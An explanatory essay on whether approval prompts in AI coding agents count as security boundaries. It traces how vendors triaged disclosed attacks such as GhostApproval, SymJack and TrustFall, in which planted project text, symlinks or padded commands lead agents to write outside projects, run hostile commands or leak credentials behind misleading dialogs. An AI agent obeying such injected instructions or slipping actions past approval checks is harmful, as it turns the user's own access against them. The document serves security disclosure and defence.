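# Whether user approval counts as a security boundary in vulnerability triage for AI tools

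## What does it mean to call an approval prompt a security boundary?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, for example by editing files, running commands or contacting other services. Before some of these actions, many agents show an approval prompt, a dialog that asks the user to agree. Security researchers have shown in several products that harm can follow after the user clicks yes, and the vendors disagree about whether such a finding is a flaw in the software. Some fix it and publish a warning, while others close the report because the user consented. Much of the disagreement is about whether the prompt is a security boundary, meaning a line between levels of trust that the vendor commits to protecting by treating a crossing as a vulnerability.

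### The life of a tool call

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because its documentation is detailed. Its language model produces only text. To change a file, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the client to carry out an action. The client is the ordinary program around the model that shows the dialogs, reads the disk and runs the commands. Nothing changes on the machine until the client acts.

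Anthropic explains that the Claude Code client, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Written instructions can shape what the model attempts, but they don't change what the client allows.

The client checks each tool call against any rules that the user or the user's employer has set. A rule that denies an action applies regardless of which other settings are on. The client also applies the session's permission mode, which Anthropic describes as the setting for how much the agent may do before it needs the user's approval. In Manual mode, the client starts with read-only access, according to Anthropic's security page. It runs a built-in set of reading commands without asking, but asks for approval before edits, tests and most other commands. The user can refuse, approve the action once, or allow it from then on. If the user approves, the client acts with the rights of the user's account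 and returns the result to the model, which reads it and writes the next tool call.

Whether a prompt appears depends on how the client interprets the proposed command. In Manual mode, Claude Code is meant to ask about any command that it cannot fully analyse or that no rule matches. The code that does this analysis can contain mistakes.

A trust dialog is much broader than a prompt to approve a single action. Claude Code shows one when the user starts it in a folder they have not yet trusted, before there is any particular action to judge. Vibe, the coding agent from the French company Mistral, works similarly. Its dialog lists the files in the folder that can configure the agent, and Vibe ignores the folder's own configuration until the user accepts. Mistral warns that the dialog does not analyse those files. They can include tool permissions and definitions of servers for the Model Context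 Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects AI applications to outside tools, so trusting a folder once can widen what the agent may do later.

Auto-approval is any setting that lets an agent act without asking a person each time. Claude Code's accept-edits mode, for example, lets the agent change files in the working folder and run a fixed set of file commands there. In its auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that exceed the request or that hostile text seems to have prompted. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode, both in a terminal and in Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. The editor also has its own equivalents, and VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a preset for OpenAI's Codex agent that sends approval requests to an automatic reviewer. VS Code cautions that even its manual setting does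 not prompt for every action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that users can't start a large task and walk away if the client asks about every file write and command. But removing those prompts also removes the person who could stop an action before it happens. Anthropic cautions that auto mode reduces prompts but doesn't guarantee safety.

### Why the client asks

An agent usually runs with the access rights of the person who started it. If that person can read private keys or delete a folder, so can the agent, unless something else restrains it. The agent also reads a lot of text written by other people. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists bug reports, code comments, documentation, error messages and web pages, and warns that all of these become instructions when the agent reads them. Text planted to exploit this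 is called a prompt injection. For example, if a developer asks the agent to fix a reported bug and the bug report contains an attacker's directions, the agent follows them with the developer's rights, so the attacker doesn't need an account on the machine.

An approval prompt lets the user judge an action before a stranger's text can make the tool use the user's access. This check is useful, but repeated prompts tire users. Anthropic lists "prompt fatigue mitigation" among its protections, meaning that users can put safe, frequent commands on a list that the client will run without asking.

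Unlike an approval prompt, a sandbox uses the operating system to restrict what a program can read, write or contact, whatever the user clicks. Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish sandboxing ("What can it touch?") from approval ("When must it ask?"), and present the sandbox as a limit that holds even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* likewise treats sandboxing as a complement to approval checks.

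In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder where the user started it. Anthropic calls this the "Working directory boundary" and adds, "The boundary is a permission prompt". A command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. This boundary is a point where the client stops and asks, then proceeds if the user approves. Whether it is also a *security* boundary depends on what Anthropic does when someone gets past it without the user's approval, or with approval the user gave for something else.

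### What happens to a report

A researcher who finds such a crossing normally reports it to the vendor. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, describes the usual steps in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The vendor validates the report, ranks it against others, develops a remedy and tells the public, and users then install the remedy. Triage is the vendor's decision on whether the report describes a vulnerability, how severe it is and what to do about it.

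Many vendors take reports through a bug bounty platform, a service that passes on researchers' findings and often handles payment. On HackerOne, one of the largest, a report begins as New, according to the company's *Report States*. If the vendor uses the platform's triage staff, they check the report first, and it then waits for the vendor to confirm its validity and severity. Triaged means the vendor has accepted the flaw as live and reproducible and passed it to its engineers. Once they have fixed it, the report goes to retesting and then to Resolved.

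GitLab's *HackerOne Process* describes how one vendor, a software development platform, handles vulnerability reports. GitLab staff re-examine HackerOne's validation and decide whether each report is out of scope, a feature, a duplicate or informative. Only valid reports get a severity score on the standard 0 to 10 CVSS scale and a due date for the repair.

HackerOne uses the status "Informative" for a report whose information is valid but calls for no action, and notes that programs often use it to imply accepted risk. The researcher loses no reputation points, but loses five for "Not Applicable", the status for a report with no valid reproducible issue. HackerOne also closes a report as informative, without any judgement of its merits, after more than 30 days of waiting for further details. An informative closure therefore does not necessarily mean that the vendor rejected the researcher's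 claims, and the vendor may have agreed with every fact in the report.

For users, what the vendor publishes matters more than the label. An accepted flaw in software that people install normally leads to an advisory and a CVE, a public identifier for a recognised vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) recommend that the record name the fixed versions, and that a vulnerability get an identifier even if it has no fix. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026), an entry in its public advisory database, describes an error in how Claude Code interpreted commands, which let untrusted commands run without the confirmation prompt. Users on automatic updates already had the fix when the advisory came out, and the entry advises those who update by hand to install the latest version. Someone running an old copy can find out that it is unsafe by looking up the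 identifier or using a scanning tool.

Fixing a flaw without publishing an advisory leaves users unaware of it. SecurityWeek's 2026 article *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* covered researcher Aonan Guan's complaint about a way around Claude Code's network sandbox. Anthropic answered that it had found and fixed the problem before receiving the report. According to *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, the fix was in the version released on March 31, 2026, but Anthropic reportedly assigned no CVE and did not mention the issue in the release notes. Users who updated were protected, but those who had pinned an older version were given no reason to update. This flaw was in a sandbox, but fixing a flaw in an approval prompt without an advisory would have the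 same consequence.

When the vendor closes a report as informative and changes nothing, new versions are as exposed as old ones, and users learn about the risk only if the researcher publishes the finding.

### Boundary or hardening

How a vendor handles a vulnerability report depends heavily on what the vendor says it is defending. Microsoft's written policy for Windows defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. If a reported flaw violates the goal of a boundary or security feature and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance.

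For example, a web browser is supposed to stop an unknown site open in one tab from reading data from a bank's site open in another. Microsoft lists this separation as a security boundary, so a way through it is a vulnerability. Windows also shuffles the positions of programs in memory, which makes it harder for an attacker who has already found another flaw to exploit it. Microsoft classes the shuffling as "defense-in-depth", its term for hardening, meaning a change that makes attacks more difficult without the vendor admitting a vulnerability. By default, Microsoft does not issue a security update for a way to defeat the shuffling alone. It states an intention to issue updates for serious breaches of the browser boundary, but reserves the right to decide otherwise according to the risk.

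Microsoft also doesn't treat a component as a security boundary unless its list names it as one, and it classifies User Account Control, the Windows consent prompt, as hardening. Calling an approval prompt a security boundary is therefore a claim about what the vendor has committed to, in addition to any claim about how well the prompt works. A vendor could classify a badly built prompt with many CVEs as a boundary and a very good one as hardening.

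This gives vendors a lot of freedom, though perhaps less than it seems. *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, an older Microsoft text, describes a product's boundaries in terms of the security it promises when people use it properly. An agent's vendor may never have published a list of boundaries like the one for Windows. But if its documentation says the client will ask before writing outside a folder, a user could fairly take that as a promise, and a researcher could fairly report cases where the promise fails.

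### Three questions inside one

"Is user approval a security boundary?" runs together three questions about quite different failures:

- (a) Is getting round the prompt a vulnerability?
- (b) Is a prompt that misdescribes the action a vulnerability?
- (c) Is harm after an accurate prompt the vendor's concern?

A hypothetical case shows the difference between them. A developer downloads a stranger's project and asks an agent to fix its failing tests, using a mode that requires approval for edits. Text hidden in the project steers the agent towards a settings file. The attack and the developer's request stay the same, and only the approval prompt varies.

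| Failure | What the developer sees | What the client does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Bypass | No prompt | Changes the project's settings file |
| (b) Misdescription | A prompt to edit the project's settings file | Changes a different file, outside the project |
| (c) Accurate prompt | A prompt with the right file and the exact change | Makes that change, which switches off a safeguard |

For bypass, Anthropic's record is fairly clear. The flaw in command interpretation received a CVE. So did the flaw described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), which let a malicious project make Claude Code send data, potentially including the user's access keys, to an attacker before the user had answered the trust dialog. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) covers a third flaw, which allowed writing outside the project and was exploitable only with accept-edits switched on. I think this case is the most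 telling because the user had already chosen not to be asked about ordinary edits, yet exceeding the limits of that permission still counted as a vulnerability. A vendor could consistently answer no to (a) by declaring the sandbox its only boundary and the prompt a courtesy, but Anthropic has not behaved that way.

Vendors disagree about misdescription. *GhostApproval*, by the security company Wiz, recounts that Wiz reported a mismatch of this kind to six vendors. Three fixed it promptly, and one rejected it as outside its threat model, the vendor's statement of which attackers and situations its product is meant to withstand. The developer had no chance to refuse the write that took place, because no prompt mentioned it. For the file that changed, the second row of the table therefore looks a lot like the first. One can still see why someone would answer yes to (a) and no to (b), since the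 control ran and the developer could refuse the action the prompt described.

When the prompt is accurate, most considerations weigh against calling the result a vulnerability. The developer saw the file and the change. Anthropic advises users working with untrusted material to review suggested commands before approving them, which assumes that the decision belongs to the user. OWASP holds that the developer who accepts and commits AI-written code is responsible for it, but it is writing about who owns code inside a development team, and that does not settle what the maker of the tool is responsible for. A vendor can decline to call the third row a vulnerability and still harden the tool, for example by adding a warning to prompts that touch sensitive settings.

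The line between (b) and (c) depends on how much "accurate" has to cover. A prompt might name the right file while the line that matters sits below the visible part of the dialog. It might show every character of a change whose effect few developers would recognise. OWASP also warns that an MCP server can alter a tool's definition after the user has approved it, so a prompt that was accurate at the time can later serve as standing permission for something else. Classifying these cases requires deciding what the user was entitled to understand from the prompt, not just how much text it displayed.

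Auto-approval also changes which cases count as a bypass. With accept-edits on, the user has chosen to allow silent changes to ordinary files in the working folder, so the first row of the table is no longer a bypass. A silent change outside the folder still is. Auto mode is harder to classify. If the classifier lets a harmful edit through, no prompt was required, so none was evaded. Anthropic promised a review but warned that it could be wrong, so it is hard to call a single bad verdict a broken boundary, even though the developer ends up with the same altered file.

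## How did six vendors answer the same report?

On 8 July 2026, Wiz published GhostApproval, which describes an old trick that worked against six coding agents: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. The trick uses a symbolic link, a folder entry that points to a file elsewhere on the disk. A program that writes to the link changes that file. An attacker can therefore prepare a project in which an apparently ordinary settings file is a link to a sensitive file outside the project folder.

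In the tests, a developer opened such a project and asked the agent to set it up. Text in the project directed the agent to what looked like a settings file, but the agent's edit changed the file outside the project. In the worst case, an attacker could run code on the developer's machine. The Hacker News found no sign of this being used in a real attack.

Programmers have had to guard against links like these since the early days of Unix, and a client can use an ordinary file operation to find where a link leads. According to The Hacker News, the tools asked for approval based on the path they were given and never checked where the write would end up.

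SecurityWeek describes Wiz, which compared the six vendors, as owned by Google, one of the six. Wiz also sells a monitoring product that detects this attack. Neither fact casts much doubt on the findings, since three vendors fixed their products after seeing them. But Google's ownership is relevant when Wiz cites Google's fix as a point against Anthropic.

### What the developer saw

The six tools did not all fail in the same way. In Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity, the developer approved an edit, but the request showed the path of a link inside the project, not the file it pointed to. Claude Code's dialog asked only whether to edit the project's settings file. Antigravity's permission dialog and Cursor's view of the proposed change also showed only the link's location.

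Amazon Q and Windsurf wrote the file to disk before consulting the developer. Amazon Q then offered an Undo button. Windsurf showed Accept and Reject buttons, which look like a request for permission, although the change had already been made. Neither tool had a "human in the loop" here, meaning a person who can stop an action before it happens. An undo button is a reasonable way to recover from an agent's mistake, but it is much weaker against an attacker, who may be able to use the change before the developer has read it.

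Augment showed no dialog. It also read files through links without asking. Wiz put a decoy credentials file outside the project and asked the agent whether the project contained any keys. The agent returned the decoy's contents in the chat.

Augment, Amazon Q and Windsurf are bypass cases because they made the write without prior approval. The other three are cases of misdescription. Amazon could fix its flaw without taking a position on whether a misleading prompt is a vulnerability.

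### Five months of replies

Wiz found the first flaw on 10 February 2026 and sent its reports between 12 February and 5 March. The table shows the status of each report at publication, with Wiz's severity ratings.

| Tool | Severity | CVE | Reported | Fix | Status on 8 July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Disputed | None | 14 February | None acknowledged; a warning exists | Rejected 15 February |
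| Augment | Critical | None | 12 and 14 February | None | Acknowledged 24 February |
| Google Antigravity | Critical | Under consideration | 26 February | 22 May | Fixed |
| Cursor | Critical | CVE-2026-50549 | 27 February | Version 3.0, dated 2 April or 5 June | Fixed |
| Windsurf (Cognition) | Critical | None | 2 March | None | Acknowledged 23 June |
| Amazon Q Developer (Amazon Web Services) | High | CVE-2026-12958 | 5 March | 27 May | Fixed |

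Wiz says the three fixes were made promptly. Google and Amazon each took about twelve weeks, much longer than the single day Anthropic took to reject the report, but rejecting a report takes less work than fixing a product.

Amazon's answer is the best documented. Amazon Web Services' bulletin of 23 June, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), describes the flaw as a missing check on links that lead outside the "workspace trust boundary". It lists the affected plugins, credits Wiz, and states that there is no workaround other than updating. Most users got the new version automatically. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 8.5 on CVSS 4.0 and 7.8 on CVSS 3.

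The same bulletin covers a second Amazon Q flaw that bears more directly on the dispute about approval. A malicious project's configuration files could make the software run commands automatically after the user opened the project and accepted the trust dialog. AWS lists the user's trust as a condition of the attack but still assigned a CVE, so it did not treat trusting the folder as accepting whatever its configuration did.

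Cursor's record is harder to interpret because another researcher had already reported much the same problem. Ravia (2026), who heads Cato AI Labs at the network security company Cato Networks, writes in *DuneSlide* that the group reported two flaws to Cursor on 19 February, one of them involving links. Cursor rejected both four days later, saying its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers, even well-known, harmless ones that pass on an attacker's text. Cato went directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened both reports on 26 February, the day before Wiz's report arrived.

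Cursor also initially said a flaw of this kind was outside its threat model, but reversed that decision within three days, after different people looked at it. Cato's persistence may have contributed to the response Wiz eventually received from Cursor. According to The Hacker News, Cursor's advisory credits both companies.

The two accounts also differ on when users were safe. Wiz says Cursor released the fix on 5 June. According to Ravia, version 3.0 came out on 2 April, and Cursor confirmed on 1 June that this version had included the fix for the link flaw from the start. If Ravia is right, 5 June was only the date of the CVE number, and people who stayed on an older version had no public reason to update for about two months.

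Wiz and the official CVE record also differ on what Cursor accepted as a vulnerability. Wiz describes a developer who clicks Accept on a change that names the wrong file. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), the CVE record, describes a client that normally checked where a write would land, but used the original path when the check failed and then wrote "without approval". The record rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists no required user interaction. Both descriptions may well come from the same faulty check, but the record doesn't show that Cursor considers a misleading prompt that the user approves to be a vulnerability in itself.

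Augment and Windsurf had promised no date for a fix. Cognition, the company behind Windsurf, took 113 days to acknowledge the report. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* described both vendors as having gone quiet, and The Hacker News advised users to keep both tools away from projects they did not trust. Augment may since have told the trade publication SC Media that it had reproduced the findings and considered them expected behaviour, according to a newsletter post, *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain*. If this second-hand account is accurate, Anthropic is no longer the only vendor denying that there is a vulnerability, and Augment's denial is the bolder one because its users had approved nothing.

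### Why Anthropic closed the report

Anthropic told Wiz that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model", and closed the report as informative. It gave two reasons. The user must confirm that they trust a folder before Claude Code starts a session there, and in Wiz's scenario the user then explicitly confirmed a permission prompt as well. On this view, the user had two chances to refuse and took neither. (How this fits Anthropic's written programme rules is a matter for a later section.)

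In its reply, Anthropic did not dispute that the prompt had named the wrong file, which fits the usual meaning of an informative closure. It also did not mention any existing protection. Wiz later noticed that current versions of Claude Code work out where a link leads and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. Wiz asked whether its report had prompted the change, and Anthropic declined to comment.

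On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic gave a fuller answer. It said the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report, as "proactive security hardening" after an internal review. It also said the refusal to comment had been an automatic reply from its triage system.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of Wiz's account, which lists 2.1.42 as the affected version. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates 2.1.32 to 5 February, as the company said, and 2.1.42 to 13 February, the day before Wiz's report. Wiz began testing on 10 February, when Claude Code had reached 2.1.38. Unless Wiz used an old copy and mislabelled it, the version it tested should already have included the warning, but the dialog it published had none.

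Several explanations would reconcile the two accounts. The warning may not have covered the kind of file Wiz used, or it may have appeared only in some versions of the dialog. On 19 February, four days after the rejection, version 2.1.49 changed the path safety prompts to show the reason for the restriction "instead of a bare prompt with no context", according to Anthropic's release notes. If the check had worked but the prompt had not shown the reason, that would fit both accounts. So would many other explanations, and neither company has published anything that settles the question.

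If Anthropic's dates are right, its engineers had already changed the product to show users where a link leads by the time its triage staff told Wiz that the omission was out of scope. The two positions are consistent, since a company can harden a product without conceding that it had a vulnerability. But the most useful reply would have been to tell Wiz that the current version already warned about this and ask why the warning had not appeared. Whoever closed the report seems not to have known about the change. The newsletter post makes a related complaint, that Anthropic's first reaction was to assign responsibility to the user and that the fuller story came out only after press questions.

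Anthropic does accept link flaws when the user has not approved the write. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code*, a copy of a published advisory, describes how links could carry writes out of Claude Code's sandbox. In March, Anthropic fixed another case in which new files could end up outside the working folder while accept-edits mode was on. The technique is much the same in all of these cases, but Anthropic's response depends on whether the user approved the write.

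Anthropic also corrects misleading dialogs without calling them vulnerabilities. The version that fixed the accept-edits case also fixed a permission prompt that had offered to allow reading a folder without showing the accompanying command. The same release stopped the trust dialog from silently enabling every MCP server a project had configured, so that users would again approve each server separately. Anthropic evidently thinks that trusting a folder should not mean agreeing to everything in it, at least for MCP servers. That makes it somewhat harder to rely on the trust dialog as the first of two consents.

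### The argument about consent

Wiz accepts that Anthropic's position is coherent, and that if the user gave real consent on both occasions, the fault lies in the user's judgement. But it argues that consent has to be informed, and calls consent "formally present but substantively empty" when the prompt names a project file and the write will change a file that controls access to the user's machine. A user who sees only the project file's name can't make the decision that the prompt is supposed to put to them.

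It isn't clear that the trust dialog fixes this. Someone who trusts a folder may be accepting the risk that its contents are hostile, but Anthropic still asks for a separate decision about editing a particular file, which suggests that trusting the folder doesn't settle everything. Anthropic could respond that the edit prompt is there to catch the agent's mistakes in a folder whose contents the user has already vouched for. Both readings are defensible, and a later section tests them.

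Wiz relies heavily on what the agent wrote while it worked. In the Claude Code test, the model's reasoning identified the supposed settings file as a link to Claude's own settings, but the dialog did not mention this. Wiz summarizes this as "The agent knew. The user didn't." That summary conflates two parts of the product. The model produced the reasoning, while the client drew the dialog from the path in the tool call, so the omission need not have been deliberate. The reasoning does show that the real destination could be found during the session, so the vendor can't claim it was unknowable.

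(The evidence here has a small flaw. Wiz also quotes Claude Code as remarking that the file was really a shell configuration file, and elsewhere attributes the identical sentence to Augment. One of the attributions may be a slip. The separate remark about Claude's settings, which Wiz says its screenshots show, is enough for the argument.)

Wiz asks whether a tool should protect its users from deceptive projects or leave users to recognise them, and writes that it doesn't claim to have "the definitive answer". It adds that "the majority of vendors" treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it, naming Google, Amazon and Cursor.

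Three of the six vendors had shipped fixes, so Wiz would have to count Augment and Windsurf to get a majority. Its table lists both as in progress, though neither had shipped or promised a specific fix. Fewer of the fixes address the question Anthropic answered, which was whether a wrong prompt that the user approved is a vulnerability. Amazon's fix has little bearing on it because Amazon Q wrote without asking first, and Cursor's CVE also describes writes without approval. That leaves Google, which fixed a dialog that named the wrong location, and Anthropic, which rejected a report about the same thing. Google owns Wiz and had not yet issued a CVE.

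None of this shows that Anthropic was right. A thin precedent is a reason to judge the consent argument on its merits, which would be the same if all six vendors had rejected it. According to The Hacker News, the security company Adversa AI also published the same pattern of link and approval in May, against a partly different set of six agents.

### What Wiz asked vendors to change

Wiz makes three recommendations:

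1. Work out where a link leads before showing the prompt.
2. Warn explicitly when the real destination lies outside the project folder.
3. Never write to the disk before the user has authorised it.

The first two deal with Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity. Wiz separates them because a correct path can still be easy to overlook, and it wants a write to a sensitive file to look very different from a write to a project file. The third deals with Amazon Q and Windsurf and, by implication, Augment's silent writes. Nothing on the list covers Augment's silent reads, which exposed credentials without changing a file.

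Cursor's flaw suggests an addition to the first recommendation. Its client tried to find the real destination, but when that failed, it continued as if the path were safe. A client that can't determine where a write will land should refuse it, or at least warn the user that the destination is unknown.

All three recommendations keep the user as the last line of defence. Dokhanian, the researcher behind GhostApproval, was less confident in that defence when he spoke to IT Brew. Its article *Coding assistants can be tricked by malicious symlinks* says the attack demonstrates that a human is not always a fail-safe. Dokhanian also expected some developers to give their tools full permission to change any file, and a better dialog would not protect developers who have switched dialogs off.

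Anthropic has since gone somewhat beyond the warning. Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) announced that accept-edits mode would ask before writing files that can run code. On 30 October, Anthropic added a setting that makes Claude Code's file-writing tools refuse any path outside the working folders, in every permission mode. With that setting on, the client refuses those paths even if the user would have approved the write. The release note doesn't specify how the setting handles links, so whether it would have stopped GhostApproval depends on whether the client checks the path it is given or where the write lands.

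## Which other reports were closed because the user had agreed?

In late August 2025, almost six months before Wiz's report, the software security company Checkmarx sent Anthropic two reports about Claude Code. Anthropic closed both as informative, also on the grounds that the user had agreed. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Cursor have since turned down reports for similar reasons. How strong their argument is depends on what was wrong with the user's consent.

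### Prompts that misled

Checkmarx's *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop* reproduces Anthropic's replies to both reports. In the first test, a project file was named so that a routine command picked up an extra, hostile part. Claude Code showed the developer the command and asked whether to run it. Anthropic answered that this gave the user "the chance to review and reject the command execution", and said it would be very interested in any way to run code without a permission prompt.

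Checkmarx then made the approval prompt hard to read. A developer asked Claude Code to deal with a GitHub bug report through a shortcut that Anthropic recommended in its guide. Instructions planted in the report led the agent to propose a command with harmless-looking text attached, long enough to fill the terminal window and push the attacker's part out of view. The developer saw what looked like a security finding and an offer to fix it. Pressing Enter ran the attacker's program, which in the test only opened a calculator.

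Anthropic closed this report too. It replied that users must check each prompt carefully before accepting it, including by "scrolling up to see the entire prompt".

A developer who scrolled up in this dialog would have found the hostile part, whereas GhostApproval's dialogs did not show where Wiz's link led. Anthropic's reason is therefore stronger here, and Checkmarx partly concedes this, comparing the policy to "buyer beware" and thanking Anthropic for being clear about what it counts as a vulnerability. Its practical objection is that every developer it tried the attack on approved the prompt, though it gives no number and admits that the attack does not work on every run. Checkmarx argues that people have learned to look out for phishing emails, but few know that an approval prompt can deceive them in the same way.

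Checkmarx's follow-up, *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, weakens the advice to scroll up. An attacker can put harmless text before the hostile part as well as after it, so a developer who scrolls back to the top finds nothing alarming there. Claude Code's dialog includes a one-line description of the action, and planted text can influence that line. This is a worse fault than a long command because the client then gives the user a false description of the action. Checkmarx reports no separate response from Anthropic on this point. It advises agent makers to limit the length of dialogs and to write the description only after the rest of the dialog is final.

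The same follow-up covers a report to Microsoft about Copilot Chat, an AI assistant that runs inside VS Code. Copilot Chat mishandled formatting marks in a proposed command. The dialog showed the command as plain text while the developer was deciding, and the marks took effect only after the developer had answered. Checkmarx saw no additional risk in that, only a danger if some agent applied the formatting earlier. Microsoft closed the report without a fix on 4 November 2025, about three weeks after receiving it, but passed the finding to its engineers. It wrote that the behaviour needed several unusual actions by the user, did not reproduce reliably and came with warnings. It also assumed that users "review and trust the code they choose to run". The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Microsoft could have closed the report simply on the grounds that the prompt was correct when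 the user answered it.

Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026), the May report, is more similar to GhostApproval because it also combined a link with an approval. The developer saw a request to copy a video file into a documentation folder. The destination was a link to the agent's own configuration, so the copy rewrote that configuration, and the agent ran a program chosen by the attacker the next time it started. Adversa reproduced this in products from six companies.

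OpenAI closed the report on its Codex agent as a false positive, calling the attack theoretical and pointing out that the user approves the copy. Google declined the report, arguing that a user who clones a hostile project and approves a command is attacking themselves. Cursor treated the report as a duplicate of an earlier one about links, which is not a judgement about consent. xAI and GitHub had not replied when Adversa published.

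Google's refusal seems inconsistent with its response to Wiz. It fixed Antigravity's misleading dialog on 22 May, four days before Adversa published, yet it declined Adversa's report on Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, and on the command-line version of Antigravity. In Wiz's test, the agent proposed an edit and the dialog gave the wrong location, while in Adversa's, the agent proposed a shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system) and the dialog reproduced it exactly. Google may therefore take responsibility for what its dialog says about a file, but not for what an accurately quoted command does. It is equally possible that Google gave the two reports to different people. Either way, the Antigravity fix is a weaker precedent than Wiz suggested.

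Anthropic rejected Adversa's report as out of scope. It cited an exclusion for links in its bug bounty rules and its position that accepting the trust dialog makes the user responsible for the folder's contents. Version 2.1.129 of Claude Code then began to warn about such copies. Adversa concludes that Anthropic rejected the report "on paper" and fixed the flaw in practice, but its own comparison of the two versions shows a more limited change. For the project's list of MCP servers, the new warning still gave the path of the link. For a private key outside the project, the only sign of the real destination was in a second option, which offered to allow access permanently. Version 2.1.128 had no comparable warning, which also fits the possibility that the February warning at issue in the Wiz dispute may have covered only some kinds of write.

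### Dialogs that were too vague

Some MCP servers are remote services, and others are programs that the client starts on the user's machine. A project can include a list of servers for the agent to use, so whoever controls the project can choose a program for the client to run.

Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published on 7 May 2026, examined what the developer sees before that happens. Adversa put a hostile server in a project and opened it in four command-line agents. In each, it reports, accepting the trust dialog was enough to start the program with the developer's full rights, before the model had done anything. The preselected answer in all four was yes, so one press of Enter would do it. The dialogs differed a good deal in what they disclosed:

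| Tool | Warning about MCP | List of the servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | None, a general question about trust | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | None, a general question about trust | No |

Claude Code's dialog read, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" Earlier versions included a warning that the project's MCP file could run code and a third option, to trust the folder with its MCP servers switched off. Version 2.1 removed both. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* gives the same account of the change.

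Gemini's list of names is the most informative of the four, but the attacker picks the names. The hostile server in Adversa's example had the name of an ordinary developer tool. The finding may not apply equally to all four products. Adversa's SymJack report, published less than three weeks later, describes Cursor's command-line agent as the only one tested that does not accept a project's servers until the user approves them.

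In March, Anthropic restored a separate approval prompt for each server. TrustFall bypassed these prompts because a project could include settings that approved its own servers. Claude Code applied those settings once the developer had trusted the folder, so the prompts never appeared.

According to Adversa, Anthropic treats the trust dialog as the security boundary for all of a project's configuration, and accepting it as consent to everything in that configuration. Anthropic had issued a CVE in October 2025 for servers that started before the dialog, because that crossed the boundary. In its view, the boundary is working as designed when a server starts after the dialog.

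Adversa does not dispute where Anthropic drew the boundary, but objects that developers cannot tell what they are agreeing to. The dialog says Claude Code can "read, edit, and execute files here", but an MCP server can read private keys and other projects anywhere on the machine. Adversa argues that a reasonable user takes "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside it, not agreeing to silent execution that reaches outside it. This argument is the weaker part of its case, because trusting someone's code usually means being willing to run it, and a program that a developer runs by hand has the same access. Its argument about timing is stronger, because most people would expect nothing to run until they asked for it. Adversa calls the lack of informed consent "not a close question", but it did not test what developers understood the dialog to mean.

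It also compares two of Claude Code's settings. If a project tries to switch off all permission prompts, the client shows a separate warning in red whose preselected answer is to exit. A project that approves its own servers sets off no such warning. Adversa considers the second setting the more dangerous, because the program starts without any decision by the model. That ranking is debatable, since an agent with no prompts can also run anything the user can. But the risks only have to be similar for the difference in warnings to need a reason. Anthropic's reason was that the settings concern different surfaces, and that the red warning is an extra layer on one of them, not evidence of a missing boundary on the other. (Anthropic had itself published an advisory in 2025 about an unclear trust dialog, which the next section sets against this answer.)

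The consent argument does not cover every variant of TrustFall. Claude Code skipped the trust dialog on automated build servers, where it runs with no person present. In its own test project, Adversa used a proposed code change to start a server that sent out the build machine's credentials. Nobody had agreed to anything, except perhaps the administrator who set up the build. Adversa reports no separate answer from Anthropic about this case.

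Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a monitoring company, tested two later releases, Codex 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185, and found that both could still run a project's code after the user trusted the folder but before the user's first request. Codex asked for a second decision on one kind of project code, hooks, which are commands that run at set moments in a session. But Datadog Security Labs notes that the user reviewed only the hook's definition, not the contents of the files it referred to.

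### Trust that outlasted what the user had seen

Suppose a developer opens a shared project in January, finds nothing wrong with it and accepts the trust dialog. In July, someone with a colleague's stolen password changes a command in the project's configuration. When the developer fetches the latest version and starts the agent, it runs the changed command without asking. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes this behaviour in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. It is a familiar kind of flaw, in which a program checks something once and keeps relying on that check after the thing has changed.

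Mindgard, which tests AI systems for security flaws, reported its findings to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within two weeks in February 2026. Anthropic closed its report as informative. OpenAI marked its report "Informational / P5", where P5 is the lowest priority on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd. Google chose "Won't Fix" because the behaviour was intended.

None of the vendors disputed the facts. In Mindgard's paraphrase, Anthropic held that trusting a workspace means trusting its contents as they change, and that users should rely on ordinary practices such as code review to catch bad changes. Google held that trust applies to the folder's path. OpenAI also considered the repository already trusted. It added that users would tire of the question if the agent asked again at every change, and that prompts would overlap if several developer tools did the same.

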